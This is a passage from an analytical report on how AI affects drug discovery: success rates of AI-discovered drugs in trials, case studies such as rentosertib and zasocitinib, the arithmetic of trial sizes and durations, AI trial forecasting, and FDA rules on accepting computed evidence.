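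The largest recent count was presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. It found 117 "AI-enabled" drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Sixty had completed Phase I, and only eight appear to have completed Phase II. The 2024 count found ten that had completed Phase II, even though its list was shorter and two years older, so the two teams must have used different inclusion rules.

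### What counts as AI-discovered, and what counts as success

Nobody keeps an official list of AI-discovered drugs. IntuitionLabs points out that the FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI to find a drug, so each count depends on how its compiler defines "AI-discovered" and on what companies say about their own work. Niazi (2026) raises both problems, along with the small sample, in *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*.

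Companies have had a financial reason to use the AI label generously. AI-native biotechs raised money at a median valuation of $78 million in 2024, compared with $40 million for biopharma companies overall, according to Fierce Biotech's *AI may be the key to reigniting VC interest in biotech*. Buyers of finished drug candidates seem to care less. "They don't care whether it was made using AI or by people," Ren Feng, co-chief executive of the AI-native company Insilico Medicine, said in City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*.

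Companies also publicize good results more than bad ones. Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short* reports that the AI-native company Recursion "quietly dropped" a rare disease drug, citing "noise in the potency" and delays in starting a trial. A researcher working from press releases could easily miss such a case, or list the drug as still active for a year or two.

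The choice of targets may explain much of the Phase I advantage. Singhera and colleagues cite Bender and his co-authors' objection that most AI-derived programmes work on established biology, with chemistry that is less likely to cause safety or absorption problems. For instance, DSP-0038, a psychiatric drug from the AI-native company Exscientia, shares its chemical scaffold with psychiatric drugs that the FDA had already approved. Such a molecule should do well in Phase I whether or not AI designed it. To isolate what AI adds, researchers would have to compare AI-discovered drugs with conventionally discovered drugs for equally familiar targets, and none of the published counts does this.

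Companies also stop some drugs for business reasons. Exscientia and the Japanese drugmaker Sumitomo developed DSP-1181 for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and Sumitomo ended the project after Phase I even though the drug had a good safety record. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a critical review, notes that such decisions can depend on competitors and company strategy as well as on the molecule. The trial can reasonably count as a success because it found no safety problem, but the drug counts as a failure in the industry averages, which measure the share of drugs that move on to the next phase.

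This choice could greatly affect the success rates. If five of the 21 Phase I successes were drugs that proved safe but went no further, counting them as failures would lower the rate to 16 out of 24, or 67%, with an interval of 47% to 82%, and there would no longer be a clear advantage over the industry. In Phase II, reclassifying a single success would lower the rate from 40% to 30%.

The comparison also favours AI because Jayatunga and colleagues counted each compound once, while Chancellor's database counts a drug once for each disease, and so records more failures.

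About half of the AI-discovered drugs were for cancer, where fewer drugs succeed than in most other fields. If that is a larger share than in the industry as a whole, comparing AI-discovered drugs with industry averages understates how well they did.

### Rentosertib

Insilico's rentosertib has the strongest claim to being AI-discovered. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars and stiffens the lungs. Insilico says that AI both identified the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and designed the molecule that blocks it. The company took 18 months to go from choosing the target to naming a candidate for the last tests before human trials. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) estimates that traditional methods would have taken three to four years.

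The Phase IIa trial enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China (De, Chakraborty and Banerjee, *Redefining drug discovery*, 2026). They took one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. According to the trial's report in *Nature Medicine*, the average change was +98 millilitres (95% interval 11 to 186) in the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and −20 millilitres (−116 to 76) in the 17 on placebo.

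The difference between the two groups is about 119 millilitres. A rough interval for it comes from combining the half-widths of the two intervals, 87.5 and 95.9:

√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130

The true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 11 millilitres to a gain of 249. The benefit rose with the dose, as it should if the drug works, which makes it less likely that the result was due to chance alone. But the trial compared three dosing schedules with placebo, and the best of three small groups tends to look better than it really is. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years.

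A careful investor might give rentosertib a much better chance of working than the average drug at this stage, but the trial can't prove that it works. Insilico began treating patients in a 320-person Phase III trial in 2026. Insilico's Ren told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have finished late-stage trials.

### Zasocitinib and the dispute over the label

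Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is further along. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that helps drive inflammation. The biotech company Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with Schrödinger, a software company, and Takeda bought it for $4 billion up front. Takeda reported positive Phase III results at the end of 2025, and the FDA should decide whether to approve it in early 2027.

Whether zasocitinib would be the first AI-discovered drug to be approved depends on the definition. Schrödinger's software calculates how tightly a molecule binds to a protein from the physics of their atoms, and uses machine learning to extend those calculations to many more molecules. Zasocitinib counts if heavy use of predictive software is enough, but not if a trained model must have proposed the target or the molecule. Nobody needed AI to find its target, TYK2, because a rival TYK2 drug from Bristol Myers Squibb reached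 the market in 2022. Fierce Biotech's *Chugai drops only AI-assisted antibody from pipeline* uses a strict definition when it says that the FDA has yet to approve an entirely AI-designed drug and that rentosertib is probably the furthest along.

The strict definition of "AI-discovered" is too narrow for judging whether predictors speed up drug development. Zasocitinib is good evidence that accurate binding predictions help chemists improve a molecule for a well-understood target, but it has little bearing on whether AI can find new targets.

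A tally should define AI-discovered drugs the same way for failures as for successes. Schrödinger halted SGR-2921, a leukaemia drug, in August 2025 after the treatment caused two deaths, and several lists of AI setbacks include it. Anyone who counts it as an AI failure should also count zasocitinib as an AI success, because both drugs came from the same kind of software.

### The drugs that companies stopped

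Most drugs fail, so a list of failures alone proves little. At ordinary success rates, about 70 of the 75 drugs in the 2024 count would not reach the market. The reasons for failure are more informative because they show whether the drugs had the problems that predictors are supposed to prevent.

| Drug | Developer | Disease | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Stopped after Phase I despite good safety |
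| A2A blocker | Exscientia | Cancer | Dropped because the useful dose was too close to the harmful one |
| BEN-2293 | BenevolentAI | Eczema | Safe, but no better than placebo in Phase II |
| Ulotaront | PsychoGenics and Sumitomo | Schizophrenia | Worked in Phase II but failed in Phase III |
| VRG50635 | Verge Genomics | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Did not get past an early trial |
| REC-994 | Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Dropped after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit |
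| SGR-2921 | Schrödinger | Leukaemia | Halted after two deaths |

Exscientia's A2A blocker and SGR-2921 had safety problems, which better molecule design should help to avoid. But pharmaphorum's *Exscientia trims pipeline to focus on top cancer prospects* reports that earlier drugs against the A2A receptor, from Acorda and MSD, had also struggled to balance safety with benefit. The problem may therefore lie partly in the receptor, in which case a better molecule could solve only part of it. Exscientia still thought the idea behind the drug was sound and had already designed backup molecules with better properties.

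BEN-2293, REC-994 and ulotaront failed for lack of convincing benefit. REC-994 is unusual because Recursion didn't design it. The company used AI on microscope images of diseased cells to find compounds that made the cells look healthy again, and picked an existing chemical. Healthier-looking cells in a dish may be a poor predictor of whether a drug will help a person with a malformed blood vessel in the brain, which is Scannell's point about predictive validity.

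Tallies of Phase II successes can include drugs that later fail in Phase III, such as ulotaront. PsychoGenics filmed mice and used AI to turn the videos into millions of data points on their behaviour, then chose molecules that changed the behaviour in the desired way. Ulotaront beat a placebo by a statistically significant margin in Phase II. The larger Phase III trials didn't repeat the result, and Sumitomo blamed an unusually strong response among patients on placebo, according to MedCity News (2023).

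"Phase II success" is a loose category in other ways too. Endpoints News reports that Recursion dropped the placebo group from one Phase II study and cut its planned enrolment to 37 people, which a spokesperson said would help the company reach Phase III sooner. Without a placebo group, doctors can't easily tell a drug's effect from natural changes in the disease.

### Cuts, mergers and money

The companies behind these drugs have struggled in recent years. BenevolentAI announced up to 180 job cuts in 2023 after BEN-2293 failed, and Recursion agreed to buy Exscientia in 2024. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, see such deals as a sign that investors had begun to distinguish companies with strong biology from those that had mostly attracted enthusiasm.

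After the merger, Recursion cut its pipeline in 2025 and laid off about a fifth of its staff. It had six active programmes left, four for cancer and two for rare diseases, and none was in late-stage trials, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Recursion axes drug programmes to streamline pipeline*. The company blamed some of the cuts on internal priorities and changes in the available treatments. Recursion's leaders had once said they aimed to discover 100 clinical-stage candidates in the company's first ten years, but it had four after roughly ten years.

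That shortfall is better evidence than the mergers. Small biotechs of every kind struggled to raise money in this period, and many would have merged or cut staff whatever software they used. But Recursion set its own target for getting candidates into trials and missed it by a factor of 25, even though easily generated predictions should have helped.

Money has since returned. AI drug discovery attracted $46 billion in investment and licensing deals in the first half of 2026, more than the $43 billion in all of 2025, according to PYMNTS. But buyers risk much less than the headline sums. Singh found that in several partnerships announced at more than $5 billion, the buyer paid only about 2% upfront. The rest depends on the drugs passing trials, so the deals do not assume clinical success.

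Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Google's parent Alphabet built around AlphaFold, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. BioSpace's *With tech backing, AI biotechs force biopharma into ‘fail-fast’ drug development* reports that this was the second-largest funding round of its type in biotech history and that the company had not yet disclosed a drug candidate. By mid-2026 it had not dosed a patient, according to IntuitionLabs. AlphaFold has helped many scientists, but Isomorphic has no clinical results yet.

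### How many Phase II results would be enough

Testing whether AI-discovered drugs beat the industry average requires choosing how large an advantage to look for. The table gives the approximate number of Phase II results needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage at the usual 5% significance threshold. It treats the industry average as known exactly.

| True success rate of AI-discovered drugs | Results needed if the industry average is 29% | Results needed if it is 40% |
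|---|---|---|
| 40% | 140 | No difference to detect |
| 45% | 67 | 760 |
| 50% | 39 | 190 |
| 60% | 18 | 47 |

Researchers have about ten results, enough to reveal a dramatic improvement, such as nine successes out of ten, but not the modest one that PitchBook and PYMNTS describe. Confirming a success rate of 45% against 29% would take 67 results. Even if all 60 drugs that had completed Phase I in the 2026 oncology count reported Phase II results, the total would fall slightly short, and some of those drugs will never start Phase II.

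The choice of baseline matters as much as the number of trials. If the fair comparison is 40%, confirming a rate of 45% would take about 760 results, more than the field is likely to produce for many years. To establish a fair baseline, researchers would have to match each AI-discovered drug with ordinary drugs for similar diseases and equally well-known targets, and count the results of both in the same way. This would take more drugs than a comparison with a fixed rate, because the success rate of the ordinary drugs is uncertain too. Detecting a difference between 40% and 29% would take about 290 drugs in each group.

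Better records would help answer this question sooner than more drugs would. If companies had to state, before Phase II started, how they had used AI to find the target or design the molecule, they couldn't call a drug AI-discovered only after seeing its results. If they also gave a reason for every programme they stopped, analysts could separate drugs that didn't work from drugs that a company no longer wanted, and could study AI-chosen targets and AI-designed molecules separately.

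## Whether better prediction can shorten clinical trials

Rentosertib's Phase III trial began in September 2026 and should take about 40 months, more than twice as long as Insilico took to get from a target to a candidate molecule. Whether AI can shorten a trial like that depends on what takes up the time.

### Where the time goes

A trial begins with a protocol, the document that sets out who may join, what they will receive and how doctors will measure the result. During start-up, the company agrees contracts with hospitals and gets approval from their ethics boards. It then recruits patients, who each go through a period of treatment and often one of follow-up. The trial can't end until the last patient to join has finished. Statisticians then check and analyse the data. A gap usually follows while the company decides whether to go on and prepares the next trial.

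*Predicting clinical trial duration via statistical and machine learning models* (Cho, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 90,366 trials. The median length was 7.5 months for Phase I, 23.3 for Phase II and 22.5 for Phase III. Duration varied more by disease than between Phases II and III. Phase III trials lasted an average of 14.8 months for vaccines, 30.5 for heart and circulation drugs, and 58.6 for cancer drugs.

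These figures mostly leave out the paperwork before and after a trial. KMR Group's *Cycle time reduction remains elusive* (2015) measured from protocol approval to the final report and found a median of 42.9 months for Phase III trials in 2012–14, up from 35.7 in 2005–07. KMR covered only 27 companies, so the two datasets aren't directly comparable, but some of the difference between them is probably time when no patient was being treated.

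Starting a clinical trial can take a year. Friends of Cancer Research's *Fast to Start, Slow to Scale* surveyed eight drug companies about the main trials of their cancer drugs between 2020 and 2025. The median time from approval of the protocol to the first open site was 124 days in the United States and 308 days elsewhere. But opening three-quarters of the planned American sites took another 309 days, compared with 34 to 126 days in other regions. The companies blamed slow budget negotiations, repeated local reviews and overstretched hospital staff. CenterWatch's *Tufts CSDD Survey Finds Study Startup Cycles Remain Inefficient for New Sites* (2018) described an earlier survey, which found that 11% of sites never opened. AI could draft the contracts and forms, but the hospital and the company would still have to agree on a price.

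IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) attributes the longer recruitment times of 2025 mainly to the number of cancer trials. It reports that cancer trials recruited faster than before but made up a larger share of all trials, which raised the overall figure. An industry-wide median can therefore rise even when recruitment for a given disease speeds up, so it is a poor test of whether AI recruitment tools work.

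The gaps between trials added up to about 17 months per drug in 2024, down from 32 in 2022, according to an IQVIA Institute announcement on Business Wire. The three-month increase in 2025 would bring the total to about 20. IQVIA's Brian O'Dwyer suggests in Applied Clinical Trials that coordinating the transitions between trials could be AI's most valuable use in trials. His company sells such services, but the idea is plausible because the gaps consist largely of decisions and preparation, with little time that can't be shortened.

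### Rentosertib's Phase III trial

Insilico Medicine announced the trial on 7 July in *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). The first patient received a dose two months later, as the company reported on 9 September (Insilico Medicine, 2026). It plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals, who will receive either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Doctors will measure forced vital capacity, as in the earlier trial, this time to see how fast it declines over the year.

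City News Service reports that the trial should run until the end of 2029. The last patient therefore has to start by about the end of 2028, which leaves up to 28 months for recruitment. Filling the trial in that time means enrolling 11 to 12 patients a month, or one per hospital every four months.

Recruitment is therefore the longest part of this trial. If AI doubled the speed of recruitment, the trial would take about 26 months instead of 40. If all 320 patients joined on the first day, the trial would still take 12 months plus the time for analysis.

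A company can also recruit faster by spending more. Celea Therapeutics is testing another drug for the same disease, also for 52 weeks, in about 1,100 patients across more than 30 countries. It expects its first results in the second half of 2029. Celea needs more patients partly because it is comparing its drug with an approved treatment, which is harder to beat than a placebo.

Zuojun Xu, who leads the rentosertib trial, expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if all goes well. The trial is due to finish more than three years after it starts, so only the upper end of his range fits the schedule.

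### Why a stronger drug needs a smaller trial

Many trials count events, such as deaths or heart attacks, and compare how quickly they occur in the treated and untreated groups. The hazard ratio (HR) is the treated group's risk at any given time divided by the untreated group's. A drug that cuts risk by 25% has an HR of 0.75.

If a trial splits patients evenly and records D events, the uncertainty in its estimate of ln HR (the standard error) is about 2/√D. Researchers usually want a false-positive rate of 5%, which requires a result 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have a 90% chance of getting such a result, they need the true effect to lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond that. So

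|ln HR| = (1.96 + 1.28) × 2/√D

and solving for D gives

events needed = 4(1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln HR)²

The table applies this to three drugs. It assumes that 20% of untreated patients have an event within a year, that every patient stays in the trial for exactly one year, and that the company recruits 100 patients a month.

| Cut in risk | Events needed | Patients needed | Months to recruit | Total months |
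|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 508 | 2,870 | 29 | 41 |
| 50% | 88 | 580 | 6 | 18 |
| 75% | 22 | 170 | 2 | 14 |

Testing a good drug instead of a modest one saves almost two years, which supports Amodei's view that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Testing an excellent drug instead of a good one saves only four months, because the trial still includes a year of treatment. In practice the saving would be even smaller, since regulators want safety data on more than 170 people.

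Better prediction helps shorten clinical trials only if it produces drugs with stronger effects, and so far there is little evidence that it does. AI-discovered drugs have done about as well as others in Phase II, where a stronger effect should be easiest to see.

The formula also shows why rentosertib's trial measures breathing instead of counting deaths. According to Insilico, patients with the disease typically survive three to four years, which implies that about 18% die each year. Among 160 untreated patients, about 29 would die in a year. If rentosertib halved the risk, about 15 would die in a treated group of the same size, for a total of 44, half of the 88 events needed. A breathing test gives useful information on every patient, so a much smaller trial can detect a difference.

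### Finding the right patients

AI can search hospital records for people who meet a trial's criteria. If a hospital finds one patient every four months, finding one more in that time would double the hospital's rate. The tools can't help if eligible patients don't exist, live too far away or refuse to take part. O'Dwyer says companies increasingly use AI for this work, but the industry figures can't be used to measure how much time it saves.

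Enrichment means selecting patients who are more likely to benefit. Suppose a drug halves the risk for a quarter of patients and does nothing for the rest. In an unselected group, the average risk falls by about 13%. Under the assumptions in the table, a trial of unselected patients would need about 2,200 events and more than 11,000 patients, and recruitment would take over nine years. If a test identified the quarter who respond, 580 patients would be enough. Recruitment would slow to 25 patients a month, but the trial would finish in about three years.

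The breast cancer drug trastuzumab won approval in 1998 after a trial of 469 women whose tumours made too much of a protein called HER2, as only a minority of breast tumours do. The trial used a laboratory test on tumour tissue to predict which patients might benefit. AI could help find more markers like HER2, and for drugs that work in only some patients, that might shorten trials more than any other kind of prediction. But a marker that picks the wrong patients would slow recruitment for no benefit.

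### Measuring something sooner

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement, such as a blood marker, used in place of the final health outcome. It can remove years of follow-up, but only if changing the marker also changes the outcome.

Novartis's heart drug pelacarsen lowers blood levels of lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol and that doctors associate with heart disease. In September 2026 Novartis announced that the drug had not reduced major heart attacks or strokes in a late-stage trial, KSL reports. A trial that measured only lipoprotein(a) would have finished much sooner, but its result would have been misleading.

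AI might find better surrogate endpoints by combining scans, blood tests and records. Researchers could confirm them only with data from trials that had run to the final outcome, so the first trials in a disease would benefit least.

### Testing several drugs at once

An adaptive trial follows preset rules for changing course as results come in, for example by dropping a dose that isn't working. A platform trial tests several drugs under one protocol, usually with a shared control group, and lets new drugs join later. This saves time because each drug doesn't need its own start-up or full control group.

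*Evaluating the efficiency of platform trials relative to stand-alone trials* simulated trials of four new antibiotics. Four separate trials that started six months apart took a median of 32 months in total, under the looser of two standards of proof. A platform that added the drugs at intervals, and compared each with control patients from the same period, took 22 months. Starting all four drugs together took 19 months. The first separate trial took only 13 months, so most of the time saved is on the later drugs. The simulated recruitment rates may not hold in real hospitals.

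The British RECOVERY trial began testing treatments for hospital patients with COVID-19 in March 2020. By June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The trial's design didn't depend on AI. A general agent might help most by persuading companies and hospitals to use such designs more often, or by handling the extra planning they require.

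### How the COVID-19 vaccines went so fast

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Testing and manufacturing took up most of the next eleven months, until the vaccine was authorised, so this case is close to the one imagined earlier, in which design is instant.

Pfizer and BioNTech combined the phases into one continuous trial and began the main part on 27 July. About 43,000 people had joined by mid-November. The companies planned to count 164 cases of COVID-19. The final analysis included 170, with 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December, less than five months after the main part began. A typical Phase III vaccine trial in Cho and colleagues' data takes about three times as long.

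This was possible because the vaccine was very effective, volunteers were plentiful, and infections were common. Even so, fewer than one in a hundred people in the placebo group fell ill during the trial. If the virus had spread at a tenth of the rate, the trial would have needed about ten times as long, or ten times as many volunteers, to collect the same number of cases. Cho and colleagues mention challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, as a way around this problem for some diseases, but nobody can run one for Alzheimer's.

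The two doses were three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted at least half of the participants to have been followed for two months after the second, so the trial would have taken almost three months even if everyone had joined on the first day. Amodei suggested that approval should have taken about two months, but that would have required regulators to accept less safety data.

Companies also removed the gaps by preparing each step before they knew the result of the previous one, and governments carried much of the financial risk. Drugmakers rarely do this because most drugs fail. If it costs $10 million to prepare for Phase III while Phase II is still running, a company with a Phase II success rate of 28% wastes about $26 million on failures for each drug that goes on to Phase III. At 56%, it wastes about $8 million. Better forecasts could therefore shorten development indirectly, by making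 it cheaper to overlap the phases.

### Fewer failures or faster answers

Forecasts could also let companies skip trials that would have failed, which lowers the cost of each approval.

Suppose 100 drugs are ready for Phase III and, at the usual success rate, 55 would succeed and 45 would fail. An AI forecaster correctly flags 60% of the failures but also wrongly flags 20% of the drugs that would have worked. If companies cancel the trials of all 38 flagged drugs, they run 62 trials, of which 44 succeed. The success rate rises from 55% to 71%. At Sertkaya's estimate of the average cost of a Phase III trial, $89.3 million, companies save about $3.4 billion. But the 44 drugs arrive no sooner, and patients lose 11 drugs that would have worked.

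Fewer failures can save time when trials have to run one after another. A rare disease, for example, may have only enough patients for one Phase III trial at a time. If each trial takes three years and one in three succeeds, the first success takes nine years on average. If one in two succeeds, it takes six. A failed trial also uses patients and hospital staff who could have taken part in other trials.

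So far, there is tentative evidence of fewer failures but not of shorter trials. Roland notes that few of the AI-enabled programmes behind IQVIA's Phase I result used AI to choose which disease or group of patients to treat, where forecasting might help most.

### Forecasting trials with simulated patients

Several companies now sell forecasts of trial results. *The startup QuantHealth claims it can predict how any patient will respond* (Buntz, 2026) describes software that simulates how individual patients would react to a new drug, so that a company can test a trial's design before enrolling anyone. QuantHealth's chief executive, Orr Inbar, calls predicting responses to a drug already on the market "the easy version". He expects AI to send many more drug candidates into trials, but says this has not happened yet.

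BioinvestGPT, a Danish startup, has put some forecasts on record. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials before the results came out, according to KSL. It was right about five of the first six:

- del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a muscle disease, would bring no significant benefit
- a melanoma vaccine from Moderna and Merck would succeed
- Wainua, a heart drug from AstraZeneca and Ionis, would have a weak benefit
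- ziltivekimab, a heart drug from Novo Nordisk, would fail its first trial
- a pneumococcal vaccine from Vaxcyte would succeed

The sixth was pelacarsen, which it expected to work. Its co-founder Bragi Lovetrue said the model had overlooked inherited differences in the size of lipoprotein(a).

Five out of six is encouraging but weak evidence. The 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 44% to 97%, and coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in nine. Four of the six trials had negative or weak results, so someone who predicted disappointment every time would have got four right. Del-desiran is the most impressive case because investors had expected a better result. Novartis's chief executive had forecast peak sales of $5 billion a year, and the company's shares fell 11% on the news.

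BioinvestGPT also predicts that Biogen's litifilimab will fail two Phase III trials in lupus, and that Takeda's zasocitinib will fail Phase II trials in Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. Results are due by the end of 2026. Diana Gallagher of Biogen points out that only two biologic drugs have been approved for lupus, so a model trained on past trials may lean towards predicting failure. The Takeda forecasts have the same problem, since about 72% of Phase II programmes fail.

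Some forecasts use simpler patterns. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans* reports that Stanford researchers used AI agents to catalogue about 50,000 past trials in under a week. Drugs whose target was concentrated in one type of cell, and whose target's gene behaved like an on-off switch, were 48% more likely to reach the market than drugs with broader targets. If that difference held for new drugs, it would help in choosing targets, but the researchers found it in trials whose results they already had. Tomašev and colleagues warn that such data show correlations, not causes, and recommend using simulations to decide what to test, not to replace experiments.

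Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computer models of molecules, told a Shanghai audience that "we don't have good computer models for patients". But he also said he would not be surprised if Phase III trials became predictable within five years, City News Service reports.

### A fair test

A convincing test of AI forecasts would cover every trial of a given kind, such as all industry Phase III trials due to report in a year, so that nobody could pick the easy ones. Companies would submit their forecasts to a third party before any results were known, as probabilities instead of yes or no.

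The AI would have to beat simple alternatives, including expert opinion, share prices and the usual success rate for the disease, which varies widely. *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (Muscara and Noll, 2026) found that 76% of flu vaccine trials completed in 2025 had positive results, compared with 35% for the main type of lung cancer and 28% for head and neck cancer. These figures mix all phases and count trials with undisclosed results as not positive, so a fair test of the AI would need more specific rates.

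Testing whether an AI system can predict Phase III results would take a modest number of trials. If 55% of trials succeed, always predicting success is right 55% of the time. Showing that an AI system beats that baseline would take about 45 trials if it is right 75% of the time, and about 190 if it is right 65% of the time. Hundreds of industry Phase III trials finish each year, so the test could be done within a year or two.

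The test would have to happen before companies rely on the forecasts. If they cancel every trial that the AI predicts will fail, nobody will find out how many of those drugs would have worked. Francisco Beca of QuantHealth expects that by the end of the decade people will think it unethical to run a trial that will probably fail. But a forecast can justify cancelling a trial only if somebody has checked similar forecasts against real results, so some trials that are predicted to fail would have to go ahead.

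Testing whether AI speeds up recruitment is easier. A company could randomly choose half the hospitals in a trial to use patient-matching software and compare how many patients each half enrols. The event formula also works here, with each new patient counted as an event. To detect a 50% increase in recruitment, the company would need about 255 patients, fewer than rentosertib's trial will enrol. Some hospitals recruit far more patients than others whatever tools they use, so it might take several trials of that size. The result would show how many months the software saves, which forecasts of success or failure can't show.

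## Whether regulators accept computed evidence in place of tests

A drug company can cancel a trial because of a forecast, but it can't skip a test that a regulator requires. Even a perfect toxicity model would save no testing time until regulators trusted it enough to accept its predictions in place of tests.

### What US rules allow

Until 2022, US law required companies to test a drug on animals before giving it to people. At the end of that year, Congress passed the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which lets companies support an application for human trials with cell tests or computer models. It also removed the requirement for animal studies of biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological drugs already on the market. The law lets the FDA accept the new kinds of evidence but doesn't require it to.

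The FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, released in April 2025, explains how the agency would use this freedom. The FDA aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years by relying on new approach methods, which are computer models, cell cultures and organ chips (small devices that keep human tissue alive under flowing liquid). It began with monoclonal antibodies, drugs made from copies of a single immune protein. Animal tests are a poor guide to how these drugs act in people because animals' immune systems often attack human proteins, which changes how much of the drug stays in the body.

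A year later, the FDA described its progress in *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026). The table shows that progress for each kind of evidence.

| Safety question | Evidence offered instead | Does it replace the usual test? |
|---|---|---|
| Could an impurity damage DNA? | Computer predictions | Yes |
| Does the drug cause skin allergies? | Validated non-animal tests | Yes |
| Is an antibody safe over months of use? | Three-month primate study plus a risk assessment, which may include models | It replaces the six-month study, under draft guidance |
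| Does the drug cause cancer? | Existing evidence, weighed together | Sometimes, saving over 1,000 animals |
| Does the drug injure the liver? | Organ chips | Not yet, though one is close to FDA acceptance |
| Does long use of other drugs cause harm? Do they harm a fetus? | No validated method | No |

The FDA assessed its own progress generously. For instance, it marks the goal of an open database of toxicity data as achieved but describes only the groundwork for one. None of these changes affects the rule that a company must show a drug's benefit in patients.

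### Two tests that companies can now skip

Drug impurities are the clearest case of a computed answer replacing a test. Manufacturing leaves traces of other chemicals in a drug, and some of them might cause mutations. Companies traditionally check for this by exposing bacteria to the chemical and counting the mutants. Under the international guideline ICH M7, a company can instead run the chemical's structure through two computer models. One must apply rules written by experts, and the other must use statistics from past results. If neither model finds a warning sign, the company can skip the bacterial test. Otherwise, it can run the test or keep the impurity below a very low limit.

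Regulators could accept computer models for drug impurities because the question is narrow, the models can be trained on thousands of chemicals with known results, and patients take only traces of an impurity. Requiring two different kinds of model also makes it less likely that both will miss a danger. But the models replace a cheap test on bacteria, and the FDA's progress report gives no example of a computer model that replaced an animal study by itself.

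The antibody rule does remove an animal study, but computation plays a smaller part. For decades, companies tested antibodies for diseases other than cancer in primates for six months. Under the draft guidance of December 2025, three months is enough if the company adds a risk assessment that weighs everything known about the drug, which can include a model's predictions, cell tests and the results of the shorter study. The FDA expects wider use of this approach, in which several methods together replace an animal study.

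### How the FDA would judge an AI model

In January 2025 the agency proposed a procedure for companies that want to use AI results as evidence, in the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It has seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning exactly what the model will do and what other evidence the company will use with it.
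3. Assess the risk that the model's output leads to a harmful decision.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Write up the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

The risk in step 3 depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so doctors have kept every trial participant in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home. The choice would depend only on the model and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high. In another, a camera system checks how full each vial of an injected drug is. A badly filled vial would also be serious, but staff still measure a sample from every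 batch, so the risk is medium.

The higher the risk, the more the company has to show. It should test the model on data not used to build it, such as from a different trial or hospital system, and give confidence intervals for its performance. If people will use the model to make decisions, the company should test the people and the model together.

A company whose model falls short in step 7 can improve the model, add safeguards, limit its use or drop it. The company can also add other evidence so that the decision relies less on the model. For a toxicity model, that evidence might be the animal study the model was meant to replace.

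The procedure doesn't cover paperwork that has no effect on safety or the reliability of results, and it doesn't cover drug discovery. A company can use AlphaFold or a molecule generator without asking permission, because the FDA judges the drug, not how the company found it. Regulation therefore does little to slow the use of narrow predictors in design, where companies use them most, but it becomes an obstacle when a company wants regulators to accept a prediction as evidence.

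The FDA had not finalized the guidance by late July 2026, a year and a half after releasing it, and companies don't have to follow it. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that leadership changes at the agency had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

In January 2026 the FDA and its European counterpart, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), released ten guiding principles for good AI practice in drug development. The FDA describes them on its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page as principles that companies "can consider", so they don't oblige anyone to accept a model's result. Agreement between regulators still matters, because a company that sells a drug in several countries has to run any test that the strictest regulator demands.

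### The first AI tool that the FDA qualified

Once the FDA formally accepts, or qualifies, a tool for a stated purpose, any company can use it for that purpose without justifying it again. In December 2025 the agency qualified its first AI tool, AIM-NASH, for trials in MASH, a disease in which fat in the liver leads to inflammation and scarring. The software helps pathologists in these trials score microscopic samples of liver tissue faster and more consistently.

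AIM-NASH could make trials smaller by scoring biopsies more consistently, though trials would still need biopsies, patients and months of treatment. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to the variance of the measurement. If disagreement between pathologists caused a fifth of that variance and the software removed all of that disagreement, a trial that needed 400 patients in each group would need 320. The true share may be quite different.

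### How much time ending animal studies would save

Developing a drug takes 117 months in total by Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, including about 70 months for the three phases of human trials. The table compares the time that could be saved on animal testing with that total. This comparison assumes that the company did no other work on the drug while it waited for the animal tests.

| Change | Months saved at most | Share of the whole path |
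|---|---|---|
| Six-month primate study cut to three | 3 | 3% |
| Six-month primate study dropped | 6 | 5% |
| All final tests before human trials dropped (Deep Phenotype's estimate) | 12 | 10% |
| Whole laboratory and animal stage dropped | 31 | 27% |

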